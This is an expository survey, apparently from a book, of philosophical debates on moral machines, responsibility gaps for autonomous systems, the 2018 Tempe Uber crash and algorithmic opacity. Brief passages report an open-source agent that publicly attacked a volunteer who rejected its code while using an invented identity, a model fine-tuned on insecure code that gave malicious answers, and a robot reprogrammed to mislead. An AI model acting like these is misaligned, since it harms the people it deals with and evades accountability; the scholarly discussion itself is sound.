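Winfield agreed that explicit ethical agents were not inevitable, but he thought it premature to halt their commercial development because it had not begun. Fabio Fossa, a philosopher in Pisa, thought Corti was a poor example because it only supports a human decision. He argued that if a health service automated the whole emergency line, it would also hand the operator's moral role to the machine.

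The critics were right that machines with moral reasoning are not inevitable, because people can decline to automate a task. But Fossa is still right that if people fully automate work that calls for moral judgement, they must either build in some way of handling the moral side or ignore it.

Machine ethicists had also argued that complex robots would need ethics of their own because engineers could not predict the robots' behaviour. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins proposed restricting where such machines operate. AlphaGo's makers could not predict its next move, but this was harmless because it only played Go. Winfield accepted that complexity was no special reason for moral machines. The philosophers Erica Neely and Alejandro Rosas, who contributed to the same joint reply, objected that such restrictions work only for narrow machines, and that a machine able to learn about anything would face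 moral questions everywhere. Such a machine was hypothetical in 2019, but people now take medical, legal and family problems to the same language model, which makes the objection much more convincing.

### Safe robots and the fourth glass of wine

Scheutz had also written that only morally competent robots could minimise harm to people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that people already keep machines safe without moral competence. They put guards on lawnmowers and sensors in lift doors, and they don't use chainsaws in nurseries. If the aim is safety, they said, engineers should call their products "safe robots", because buyers may take "moral" to mean that a robot cares about them.

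Fossa answered with the case of a very weak patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating and die. Her care robot keeps feeding her. It is safe, in that it never hurts her physically, but it arguably wrongs her. The Andersons described the reverse case, in which a robot minding a child rightly knocks him over to stop him running in front of a car.

These cases show that a robot can be safe without being morally acceptable, as the critics themselves had said, but they don't show that it has to reason about morality. As with the Andersons' home-care robot, a designer could add a rule for each case in advance, such as "stop feeding a competent patient who refuses", unless there were too many cases to list.

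Another proposed benefit was that a moral robot could refuse to help people do wrong. The critics doubted that anyone could program it to recognise misuse. They imagined a woman who has been drinking and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car's breath tester will not let it start. They also imagined an elderly person asking a robot for a fourth glass of wine.

In the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, Neely called preventing misuse "a pretty bad reason" for building moral machines, since people can misuse almost anything. But she thought the wine case had an answer. If someone has accepted a robot to look after his health, it should probably refuse, but if it merely fetches what he cannot reach, it should bring the glass. In palliative care, the wine might do him more good than harm. Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, thought a breath tester should never make moral decisions.

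The breath tester is a strange example for the critics to choose, because an ordinary one applies a fixed rule without any moral reasoning, and here that rule leaves the woman with her attacker. Keeping moral reasoning out of the device does not avoid the hard question, since whoever wrote the rule has already answered it for her.

### Trust, judgement and understanding

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins asked what exactly people should trust if machine ethicists want the public to trust robots. Trust in an algorithm calls for openness about how it works, trust in designers for a code of conduct, and trust in the development process for standards and certificates. None of these requires a robot that reasons morally. Winfield was also sceptical, and noted that nobody had run field trials. He thought an elderly woman might come to trust a care robot if it could tell her why it had just done something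 and what it would do if she fell, and then behaved as she expected. Poulsen cited his own study, in which 102 people found a care robot that respected its user's values acceptable, but people can accept a machine without trusting it.

The boldest claim was that machines would reason about morality better than people. Gips had written that few people live as moral saints but a robot could. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that nobody could verify that machines reason better without knowing the moral truth, and that philosophers have serious objections to every account of how we might know it. They added that emotions may be necessary for moral judgement, and that people who leave their decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them.

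Rosas thought the demand for moral truth was too strict. People usually know they should not cheat but do so because they are tempted, so a machine without selfish motives could improve on them without any new moral discovery. This is a good answer, since one doesn't need a theory of moral truth to see that a judge who takes bribes is worse than one who does not. But it supports only the possibility of better machines, and Winfield said existing ones were in no sense better than people.

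Poulsen compared the worry about lost skill with Socrates's complaint that writing would make people forgetful, and Neely said that she does not use a calculator for all her arithmetic. Neely's example is not very reassuring, since many people who own a calculator can no longer do long division.

In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated moral advice from the language model GPT-4o as slightly more trustworthy and correct than the advice in "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column. This suggests that people will trust a machine's moral advice, at least when rating it in a study. But the ratings measure how good the advice seems to readers, and advice that seems good is most likely to replace their own thinking.

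The remaining reason for building moral machines was that it would teach us about morality. The critics objected that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason, which depends on emotion, evolutionary history and irrelevant details of the situation. This objection is a reason not to use a Kantian program as a model of the human mind, but it doesn't undermine the Andersons' hope of finding principles implicit in ethicists' judgements, or Winfield's interest in what a machine needs in order to behave ethically at all.

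### What the two sides meant by a moral agent

Fossa thought the critics were wrong to write as if an artificial moral agent had to resemble a human one. He meant a "morally sensitive" tool that carries out its task within limits people care about, and such a tool needs no emotions and has no claim to rights. The Andersons likewise wanted machines that act on ethical decisions but cannot choose wrongly, and they wanted people to take the blame when the machines behave badly.

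The debates about emotions, deception and superior judgement therefore depend heavily on how "moral agent" is defined. Most of the eight co-authors agreed that moral agents in the sense of something like a person were not foreseeable, and Winfield considered them to be of theoretical interest only. In *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, Sison and Redín (2021) supported the critics for a deeper reason, arguing that machines produce results but do not act voluntarily. This is also an objection to calling the machine an agent, which someone building a tool can accept.

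The two sides disagreed less in practice than the tone of the debate suggests, and a person could consistently accept both papers' main recommendations. The critics wanted a moratorium only on commercial sale, and they wanted academics to continue studying the subject. All eight co-authors thought the research worthwhile, though Winfield doubted that it was wise to use such machines outside the laboratory.

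### Kant's objection to a Kantian machine

In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens complained that machine ethicists asked whether a machine could follow a given moral theory, but never whether the theory would allow them to build the machine. His test case was Kant's ethics, which looks suited to computers because Kant judged an action by whether everyone could act on the principle behind it. *Deontological Machine Ethics* (Powers, 2005) suggested that a program could check such principles for consistency. For example, if everyone followed the principle "make a false promise whenever you need money", nobody would believe promises and the principle would defeat itself, so the program would forbid the action. Powers worried that the check might catch only obvious contradictions like this one.

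For Kant, a moral agent must be rational and free as well as able to pass the test. In *Autonomous Reboot*, White presents Tonkens's argument as a dilemma. If engineers fail to build a free machine, they have a tool that follows their rules. If they succeed, they have made a being with dignity that is meant to serve other people's purposes, and Kant forbids treating such a being merely as a means. It would also be able to do wrong, which machine ethicists do not want, and it would deserve rights. Anthony Beavers similarly argues in *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* that we cannot morally want robots to be genuine moral agents.

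The word "merely" allows engineers to build a free machine for a purpose if they also respect its own aims, just as parents who want a child partly to help on the farm do no wrong if they also respect the child's. Engineers could do this by letting the machine refuse the work, though few companies would pay for a product that might refuse to work. White goes further and argues that morality requires us to create fully autonomous machines and to give human rights to the right kinds of them. By contrast, Benossi and Bernecker argue in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics* that people may prevent robots from becoming moral persons because doing so is consistent with respect for human life and its rational nature.

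Rosas questioned whether a moral agent has to be capable of wrongdoing. Kant himself described a "holy will", which follows the moral law spontaneously and without temptation, and Rosas thought a machine might have one. But Kant's example was God, not a program that cannot depart from its instructions. Tonkens's objection is serious for anyone who hopes to sell free Kantian agents, but it has little force against a program that runs Powers's test, since nobody wrongs the program by using it.

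### Hew's mousetrap

A mousetrap deserves neither praise nor blame for what it catches. Generalising from this example in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, Hew (2014) argued that responsibility depends on where a machine's rules come from. If tracing the source of those rules, then the source of that source's rules, and so on, always leads in a finite number of steps to people outside the system, then the machine is not a moral agent and those people hold all the responsibility.

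Hew argued that a machine that learns still depends on its makers' rules, because the program that changes its rules with experience stays as a programmer wrote it. To end that dependence, a system would have to rewrite the rules by which it rewrites itself until none of its makers' work remained. He thought this possible in principle but beyond foreseeable technology. AI systems that write code for later systems bring it closer, although people still start the process and set its aims.

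Hew's reviewers asked whether responsibility might dwindle if machines built other machines over many generations. He answered that a mousetrap at the end of a long line of machines is still a mousetrap, and that the length of the line cannot make the mousetrap praiseworthy or free the people who started the line from responsibility.

Hew says that an adult in her right mind passes his test because she helps supply her own rules. But Powers's reply to Johnson, that genes and upbringing shape people too, applies equally to Hew. Suppose also that an exact copy of a learning program arose by accident. Hew's test would not rule out the copy as a moral agent, because no chain would lead back to a programmer, even though the copy would learn and behave just like the original. The test is better at identifying who should answer for a machine than at showing whether the machine is a moral agent.

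Hew also left open whether anyone ought to build artificial moral agents. The Andersons could accept his conclusion and keep their programs, since they too wanted designers and builders to be held to blame.

### Changing one line of code

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) raised a problem that does not depend on any definition of agency. They put two small humanoid robots in an arena with two buttons, one right and one wrong. One robot stood in for a person and did not know which button was right. The other, the assistant, knew the answer and watched where the first robot was heading.

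About once a second, the assistant considered five options: do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either button. It predicted where both robots would end up and scored each position by its distance *d*, in metres, from the wrong button:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

The "person" and the assistant each received a score. A robot standing on the wrong button scored about 0.08, and one a metre away from it scored almost 1. The assistant chose the option with the highest total value if the options differed enough to matter. The two researchers then changed only the line that defined this value.

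| Version | Value to maximise | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q*ₕ | Points out the right button when the "person" heads for the wrong one |
| Competitive | *q*ₑ | Goes to the right button itself, whatever the "person" does |
| Aggressive | −*q*ₕ | Points to the wrong button when the "person" heads for the right one |

To help someone, the robot had to predict what she would do and know what was good for her, and the aggressive version used the same knowledge to make her lose. An ordinary robot without this knowledge could still run her over, but it could not deliberately mislead her. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots check their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but they thought a determined designer or hacker would bypass this check. They still supported building ethical robots, but concluded that preventing misuse requires law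 and regulation.

The experiment is a good argument for protecting the code, but it does not show that ethical robots do more harm than good, because someone who wants a manipulative robot can build one without help from machine ethicists. The robot's morality was also contained in a single line of code. Language models have no such line, but they have a related weakness. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming.

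### Bryson's case for robots as tools

While working on a humanoid robot in the 1990s, Joanna Bryson was astonished when colleagues told her that unplugging it would be wrong, though it did not function. She wrote about the experience, but her argument attracted little attention until she gave it a more provocative title, as she recalled in Imaginary Worlds' *The Robot Uprising*.

*Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010) uses "slaves" to mean servants that people own. Bryson claimed that servants are useful provided nobody is dehumanised, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person. She held that it is right for people to own robots and would be wrong to let anyone think robots are persons. People who make this mistake may give machines the time and affection they owe to each other. Institutions can also use it to avoid responsibility. Bryson compared blaming a military robot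 to blaming only the privates for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, when their commanders had created the conditions they worked in.

Bryson therefore assigned duties to robot builders. They should back up a robot's memories and mass-produce its body, so that nobody hesitates between saving a robot and saving a person from a fire. They should also not make it suffer, and avoid making it look human. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2016), she accepted that a society could decide to treat machines as moral agents or patients. But she argued that people design both the machines and the moral rules, and can choose not to create anything to which they would owe obligations.

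Some critics objected to the word "slaves", and Bryson later accepted that nobody can use it without invoking its human history. Others feared that people who mistreat humanlike machines will become crueller to each other. Bryson thought this was the best argument against her, and answered that a robot's appearance should not deceive people and that its workings should be open to inspection. People can, after all, cry over a character in a novel and still know the character is fictional.

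The foreword to *The Machine Question*, a volume that Bryson helped to edit, describes how moral concern has widened from "other men" to foreigners, women, animals and the environment, and suggests that machines may come next. But women and foreigners could be wronged even before anyone recognised it, and this history does not show that a robot can be wronged. Birhane and van Dijk (2020) denied that robots are the kind of thing that can have rights, and thought the debate distracted from the people whom technology was already harming.

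Bryson's position permits more machine ethics than her paper's title suggests. She did not object to AI that improves human decisions, and a care robot that follows the Andersons' rule could be a tool in her sense as long as its makers are accountable for it. She objected to saying that the robot itself makes the ethical decision.

Bryson's argument relies most on the claim that people determine what robots want. This was reasonable for the machines she was describing, whose builders wrote their goals directly. Developers of language models often learn how the models behave only after training, so they cannot be as sure that they left out everything that might matter morally. In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare. Bryson would say that a company with such doubts should build a different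 machine.

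## Who is responsible when an autonomous machine causes harm?

Bryson and the Andersons wanted people to be held responsible for their machines. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that this would sometimes be unfair, because the makers and users of a machine that learns may have too little control over it to deserve the blame. Philosophers debated his argument for much of the next decade, mostly using invented examples, and a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 gave them a real case.

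### Matthias's lift

Matthias starts *The responsibility gap* with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for harm involving a product. If someone burns her house down with an ordinary candle, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to explode. Responsibility goes with control, and the manufacturer passes control to the user through instructions that describe what the product will do.

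Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives on the basis of them.
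2. The maker of a learning machine lacks this control, because the machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory.
3. The operator often lacks it too, because the machine works too fast for her to supervise or has information that she does not.
4. Therefore learning machines will cause some harms for which it is fair to hold neither the maker nor the operator responsible.

A lift that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so a mistake does not necessarily mean that anyone did their job badly. Matthias thought that modern societies would not give up such machines, and that morality and law would have to change instead.

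The second premise is the easiest to doubt. The maker can foresee that the lift will sometimes strand somebody, even if not that it will strand this executive on this floor. Matthias dismissed this reply in a footnote, saying that a statistic about how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against errors. But people are often responsible for risks that they know only as statistics. A driver who speeds past a school is responsible for endangering the children there, even though she does not know whether she will hit one, or which one.

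Matthias also treated moral and legal responsibility together. The law can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. This compensates the victim but does not settle whether anyone deserves blame.

### Sparrow's bomber

The philosopher Robert Sparrow used a similar argument against autonomous weapons. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) describes an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned; it acts for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom they should try for this bombing, and he rejects each candidate.

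- **The programmers** are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. A weapon that learns will also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares them to parents, whom nobody blames for what their grown-up children do.
- **The commanding officer** is the armed forces' preferred answer, since an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, though, the officer's orders do not determine whom it kills, and blaming him becomes unfair.
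- **The machine** could be responsible only if people could punish it, which would require it to suffer in a way that moved us. If it later turned out to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had wronged it. Sparrow expected no such machine in the foreseeable future. He added that if one existed, its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, so armies would have gained nothing by sending it.

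Sparrow also relies on a principle of just war that somebody must be able to answer for each death. He says that to kill people without anyone taking responsibility is to treat them like vermin. He accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's responsibility, but argues that an army should not use a weapon that typically causes them.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can decide whom to shoot but are too young to be fully responsible for it. The comparison also suggests an answer to his argument. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. His crime was putting them in that position, regardless of who was to blame for each killing. A court could similarly hold an officer responsible for releasing a weapon that no one can control. Sparrow might reply that the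 victims' families want someone to answer for the deaths, not just for the risk. But an officer who orders artillery fire also controls only the risk, and Sparrow agrees that the officer is responsible for stray shells.

Other critics thought that people remain responsible for the weapon's choices. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can be used to settle who is responsible. Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, finds it incoherent to say that a machine makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. He would treat the weapon as an institution in physical form, with people behind it. Robillard's objection is too strong, because child soldiers can make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. But Sparrow still has to show that a future weapon would be more like a child than an artillery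 shell, and he admits that the kind of autonomy he means is "somewhat mysterious".

Lawyers have looked for existing rules that would cover harm caused by autonomous machines. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Danaher's post for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, discusses an overview of such rules by the legal theorist Neha Jain. An obvious candidate is command responsibility, under which commanders answer for crimes that they should have stopped their subordinates from committing. But this rule requires the subordinate to have committed a crime, which a machine cannot do because it cannot have a guilty mind.

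Armies could avoid the problem by requiring a person to approve every attack. Sparrow doubted that this requirement would last, because battles move faster than people can decide and an enemy can jam the radio link. The car in the Arizona crash had a human supervisor, and her presence made responsibility harder to assign.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what happened from the car's data. The following timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated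 Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | "Vehicle" and "other" in turn | The software predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | The software made the same two predictions again |
| 1.5 | Other, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer round her |
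| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's lane | The software held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounded and the software began a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez took the wheel, at 39 mph |

Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for people crossing the road outside a crossing. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. The engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They had also programmed the car not to brake hard when doing so could soften a collision but not prevent it.

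The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have avoided her in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to under 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, and it named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. About five months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had no dedicated safety manager. Its supervisors rarely looked at the videos of operators at work, although in less than a year they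 had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Research in aviation and other industries had shown that people are very bad at monitoring an automatic system that seldom fails.

The NTSB does not assign blame, and litigants may not use its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the criminal case to another county. There, Sheila Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, in a short letter that gave no reasons. The local office then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber's staff on her work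 phone, while the television show played on a second phone on the passenger seat. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its tests in Arizona.

### Four accounts of the same crash

Matthias's argument does not fit this crash well. Uber knew that its software would sometimes fail, which is why it paid Vasquez to monitor the car, even though nobody at the company could have predicted that the software would take Herzberg for a vehicle and then for a bicycle. People also chose the braking delay, the single operator and the lax supervision. The harder problem is how to divide responsibility among the people involved, and the main replies to Matthias and Sparrow differ on this.

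Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that a self-driving car acts together with the people who supervise it and have authority over it. The car has a simple kind of agency, because it pursues goals and responds to its surroundings, but it does not act alone. To find out who is responsible, he would ask who can stop the car, who can change its software, whose preferences it follows and who understands it best. In Tempe, Vasquez could stop the car, and Uber was the answer to the other three questions. When Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from later that year, the car classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. Nyholm's questions identify the right people but don't determine how to divide responsibility between an employee who could have braked and a company that could have improved the software first.

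Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, also writing in 2018, wanted to know what "meaningful human control" over a machine would require. Campaigners and diplomats had been using the phrase in the debate on autonomous weapons, but had not agreed on what it meant. The two philosophers proposed two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
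- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Uber's car failed the tracking condition. Everyone concerned had a compelling reason not to hit pedestrians, but the software responded to that reason unreliably when a pedestrian was not at a crossing. It is less clear whether the tracing condition was met. Vasquez had at least three weeks' training and had completed the same route 73 times. She knew that the software could fail and that preventing a crash was her job, so she formally met the condition, but people are bad at the kind of monitoring her job required. The tracing condition should therefore also require that the person be able to do what her role demands, as well as understand it. An engineer who applied this stricter version before the crash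 would have had good grounds to object when Uber removed the second operator.

Writing about military robots in 2014, Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman argued that people, rather than technology, determine who is responsible. People do this through job descriptions, contracts, engineering standards and laws, often while a technology is still developing. The following year, Johnson applied this point to Matthias's argument, claiming that there will be a responsibility gap only if people agree to use machines for which nobody is responsible.

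The Tempe crash supports Johnson and Noorman's account as a description of how responsibility is assigned. When Uber began its tests there, Arizona required only that somebody, inside or outside the car, could direct it if necessary. Uber gave that role to one employee, Vasquez. The Hill's *Back-up Uber driver charged in fatal crash of autonomous car* quotes the county attorney, Allister Adel, on the duty of any driver "behind the wheel" to control the vehicle safely. This was an existing kind of responsibility, so nobody had to invent a new one. But Vasquez had no say in the job description, which Uber wrote, or in the state's minimal requirements. Because a practice can assign responsibility clearly but unfairly, Johnson and Noorman's account needs a standard of fairness from outside the practice.

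Daniel Tigard argued in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap", which appeared online in 2020, that the ordinary ways of holding people responsible were flexible enough for the new machines. We can ask people to explain a decision, make amends or change their ways even when they neither intended nor foresaw the harm. The Uber case fits this view, since many people could be asked to do these things.

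One careless company does not refute Matthias, however, because his argument is about harms that occur even when everyone has taken proper care. Suppose Uber had kept two alert operators in the car, left the Volvo's automatic braking on, and tested the software on people crossing in the middle of the road, and the car had still killed someone. Nobody might then have been to blame. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm; nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. If a careful company's fatal crash is like that, it is a familiar kind of tragedy. A responsibility gap is more troubling when people would normally insist that someone answer for the harm, as with Sparrow's bombed prisoners, or when a company profits from risks it never has to answer for.

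### The person nearest the accident

In "Robots, law and the retribution gap" (2016), Danaher argued that when someone suffers serious harm, people look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and many philosophers think they are right to do so. As robots cause more of the harm, people will more often find nobody who deserves it, because a robot cannot deserve punishment and its makers and users may have done nothing bad enough. Danaher called this mismatch a retribution gap. Compensation cannot fill it, because paying a victim's family does not punish anybody. He warned that people might punish scapegoats instead or lose respect for the law, although he also saw an opportunity for those who want to abandon retribution.

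The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall wrongly on a human operator who had limited control over it. She called this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, lost control.

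Many people would put Vasquez in this category. According to Streetsblog's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020), road-safety campaigners objected that prosecutors had charged only her, and not her employer, the car's designers or whoever designed a dangerous road. Her lawyer told the court that a crash was inevitable once Uber had put her in the car alone.

Elish's description only partly fits Vasquez, though. She could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe if she had been watching the road, and looking at a phone broke a company rule. She was responsible for a serious failure, and Uber's decisions made that failure much more likely. The strongest objection to the outcome is that prosecutors charged only her.

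American civil courts can divide responsibility more finely. In August 2025 a Florida jury considered a 2019 crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot reached for a dropped phone and his car killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides. The jury put 67 per cent of the responsibility on the driver and 33 per cent on Tesla. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, on top of the company's share of the compensation. Tesla said it would appeal. Punitive damages are meant to punish, so Danaher's gap may be narrower than he feared if people are satisfied when a court punishes a company instead of a person.

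### Electronic persons

Another proposal was to make the machine itself liable. In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law and robots, drafted by the Luxembourg politician Mady Delvaux. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a new legal status for the most sophisticated robots. As "electronic persons", these robots would have to make good any damage they caused. The idea had a precedent in company law, which treats a company as a person because it can own money and be sued by its victims, even though it has no feelings.

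More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics opposed legal personhood for robots in an open letter in 2018. They thought the idea overestimated what robots could do, and they rejected the comparison with companies because a company has people who direct it. Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had raised a more practical objection in 2017. A business could hand its riskiest work to an electronic person that owned very little, and anyone harmed could then recover little by suing.

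The Tempe crash illustrates this objection. Herzberg's family obtained a settlement from Uber without the car needing any new legal status. If the Volvo had been an electronic person, Uber's lawyers could have told the family to claim against the car. Air Canada tried a similar defence in 2024, after its website's chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers, arguing in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

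The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have no legal personality. European lawmakers instead extended manufacturers' liability. A directive that applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 counts software as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and harmed them, but not that the maker was careless. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale.

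Matthias also gave the example of a robot dog that teaches itself to gallop and injures a child. Under these rules, its maker could not escape liability just because the dog had learned to gallop on its own. In most cases, the maker could still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, so a small part of Matthias's gap remains in the law.

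### Agents with no known owner

The car in Tempe had an obvious owner, but an AI agent may not. Almost anyone can now set up a language model to carry out long tasks online with little supervision. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible "regardless of effort", where accountability means having to explain one's conduct and face the consequences. They drew on 15 papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals to identify 20 conditions that can have this effect, such as responsibility spread across too many people. They found 17 of these conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

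Nguyen and colleagues cite a source that describes an OpenClaw agent that submitted code to an open-source project. When the volunteer Scott Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent publicly attacked him. It operated under an invented human identity, and Nguyen and colleagues note that nobody could identify the person running it.

This problem differs from the one Matthias described, because somebody started the agent and may well be to blame, just as a hit-and-run driver is to blame even if the police never find him. Number plates make drivers easier to find, and a register of agents or a requirement that hosting companies identify their customers might do the same for people who start agents. Nguyen and colleagues can accept this, because they mean only that accountability is impossible under the existing arrangement, which is a less pessimistic claim than their title suggests.

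Responsibility can also be unclear when an agent has a known owner, because many crimes require intent. If a manager tells an agent to raise profits and it commits fraud, no human may have intended the fraud. "Law-Following AI" (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and that developers design agents to refuse to break important laws. Unlike electronic personhood, this would not require the agent to own anything, and the people behind it would remain liable. Courts could find the agent's conduct unlawful and then ask who had built or used an agent that would behave that way.

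Developers of such agents can also less plausibly claim than Matthias's lift company that they could not have known. Before releasing a model, the leading companies test how often it deceives users or breaks rules, and they publish many of the results. They cannot predict which user an agent will harm or when, but they often have an estimate of how often it misbehaves in tests.

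## What makes an algorithm opaque, and how much does explaining it help?

A person who wants to challenge a machine's decision first has to find out how the machine reached it. When a petrol pump rejected Colin Allen's credit card, someone at the card company could look up the reason. Other people never learn the reason, either because the company keeps it secret or because nobody there knows it. During the 2010s, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists argued about how to solve this problem and how much a solution would help.

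### Burrell's three sources of opacity

In "How the Machine 'Thinks'" (2016), Jenna Burrell, who studied the social side of computing at Berkeley, argued that people were using the word "opacity" for three separate problems. She had read the technical literature and experimented with the code of small classifiers, which are programs that sort things into categories. She distinguished these sources of opacity:

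- Secrecy: a company or a government hides how its system works, to protect it from competitors, from cheats or from scrutiny.
- Lack of technical skill: most people cannot read code, so publishing it would not help them.
- The scale and workings of machine learning: even an expert with the code and the data may be unable to follow how the system turns its input into an answer.

One of Burrell's examples was a simple spam filter. It ignored the order of the words in an email and gave each word a weight, with high weights for words such as "click", "guarantee" and "our". Anyone can read the list of weights, but people do not think about spam this way. They recognise types of message, such as a stranger's request for help moving a fortune out of Nigeria. The filter has no such categories, and it is hard to say why "our" should count against an email.

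Her other example was a neural network that reads handwritten digits. A person might say that an 8 has two closed loops and a 7 has a bar across the top. The units in the network's "hidden layer", which sits between the image and the answer, did not correspond to loops, bars or any other parts that people would name. Even a toy network with 400 pixels, 25 hidden units and 10 possible answers has 400 × 25 + 25 × 10 = 10,250 connections, each with its own weight.

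Each remedy removes only one obstacle. A law forcing companies to publish their code would end secrecy, but only programmers could use the code, and the digit-reading network would be as hard to follow as before. Publishing a spam filter's code would also help spammers get past it. Burrell therefore discussed letting independent auditors examine code in confidence. Teaching more people to program would help with the lack of skill. For machine learning itself, she considered using simpler models, giving users tools that show part of a classifier's logic, and keeping such systems out of some critical decisions.

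Burrell's distinction also makes it easier to notice when a company says its system is too complex for anyone to explain but is actually keeping a fairly simple formula secret.

### Pasquale on secrecy

*The Black Box Society* (2015), by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, is mostly about companies that hide their methods. The title refers both to the recorder that stores what happens on an aircraft and to a device whose workings outsiders can't see. Pasquale argued that credit agencies, search engines and banks were becoming black boxes in both senses, because they were recording more about people while revealing less about themselves.

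Frank Pasquale described three ways companies keep information from outsiders. A company can lock the information away physically or technically. It can use the law, for example by claiming a trade secret or making staff sign confidentiality agreements. Or it can obfuscate, by releasing so much complicated material that nobody finds the part that matters. In credit scoring, for example, a borrower may know that the agency considers her payment history and her debts, but not how much each one counts, so she cannot tell whether closing an old account would raise or lower her score.

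Pasquale proposed "qualified transparency", in which companies disclose some information only to regulators or other trusted bodies, not to the public. This answers the objection that public disclosure would help cheats and competitors. It works best when someone inside the company can explain the system, and less well for a neural network that its own engineers cannot understand.

### How LIME explains one decision

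Meanwhile, computer scientists had started to build tools for explaining systems that nobody could read. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of the best known, LIME, which was designed to work on any classifier. LIME explains a single output rather than the whole system. It makes small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results.

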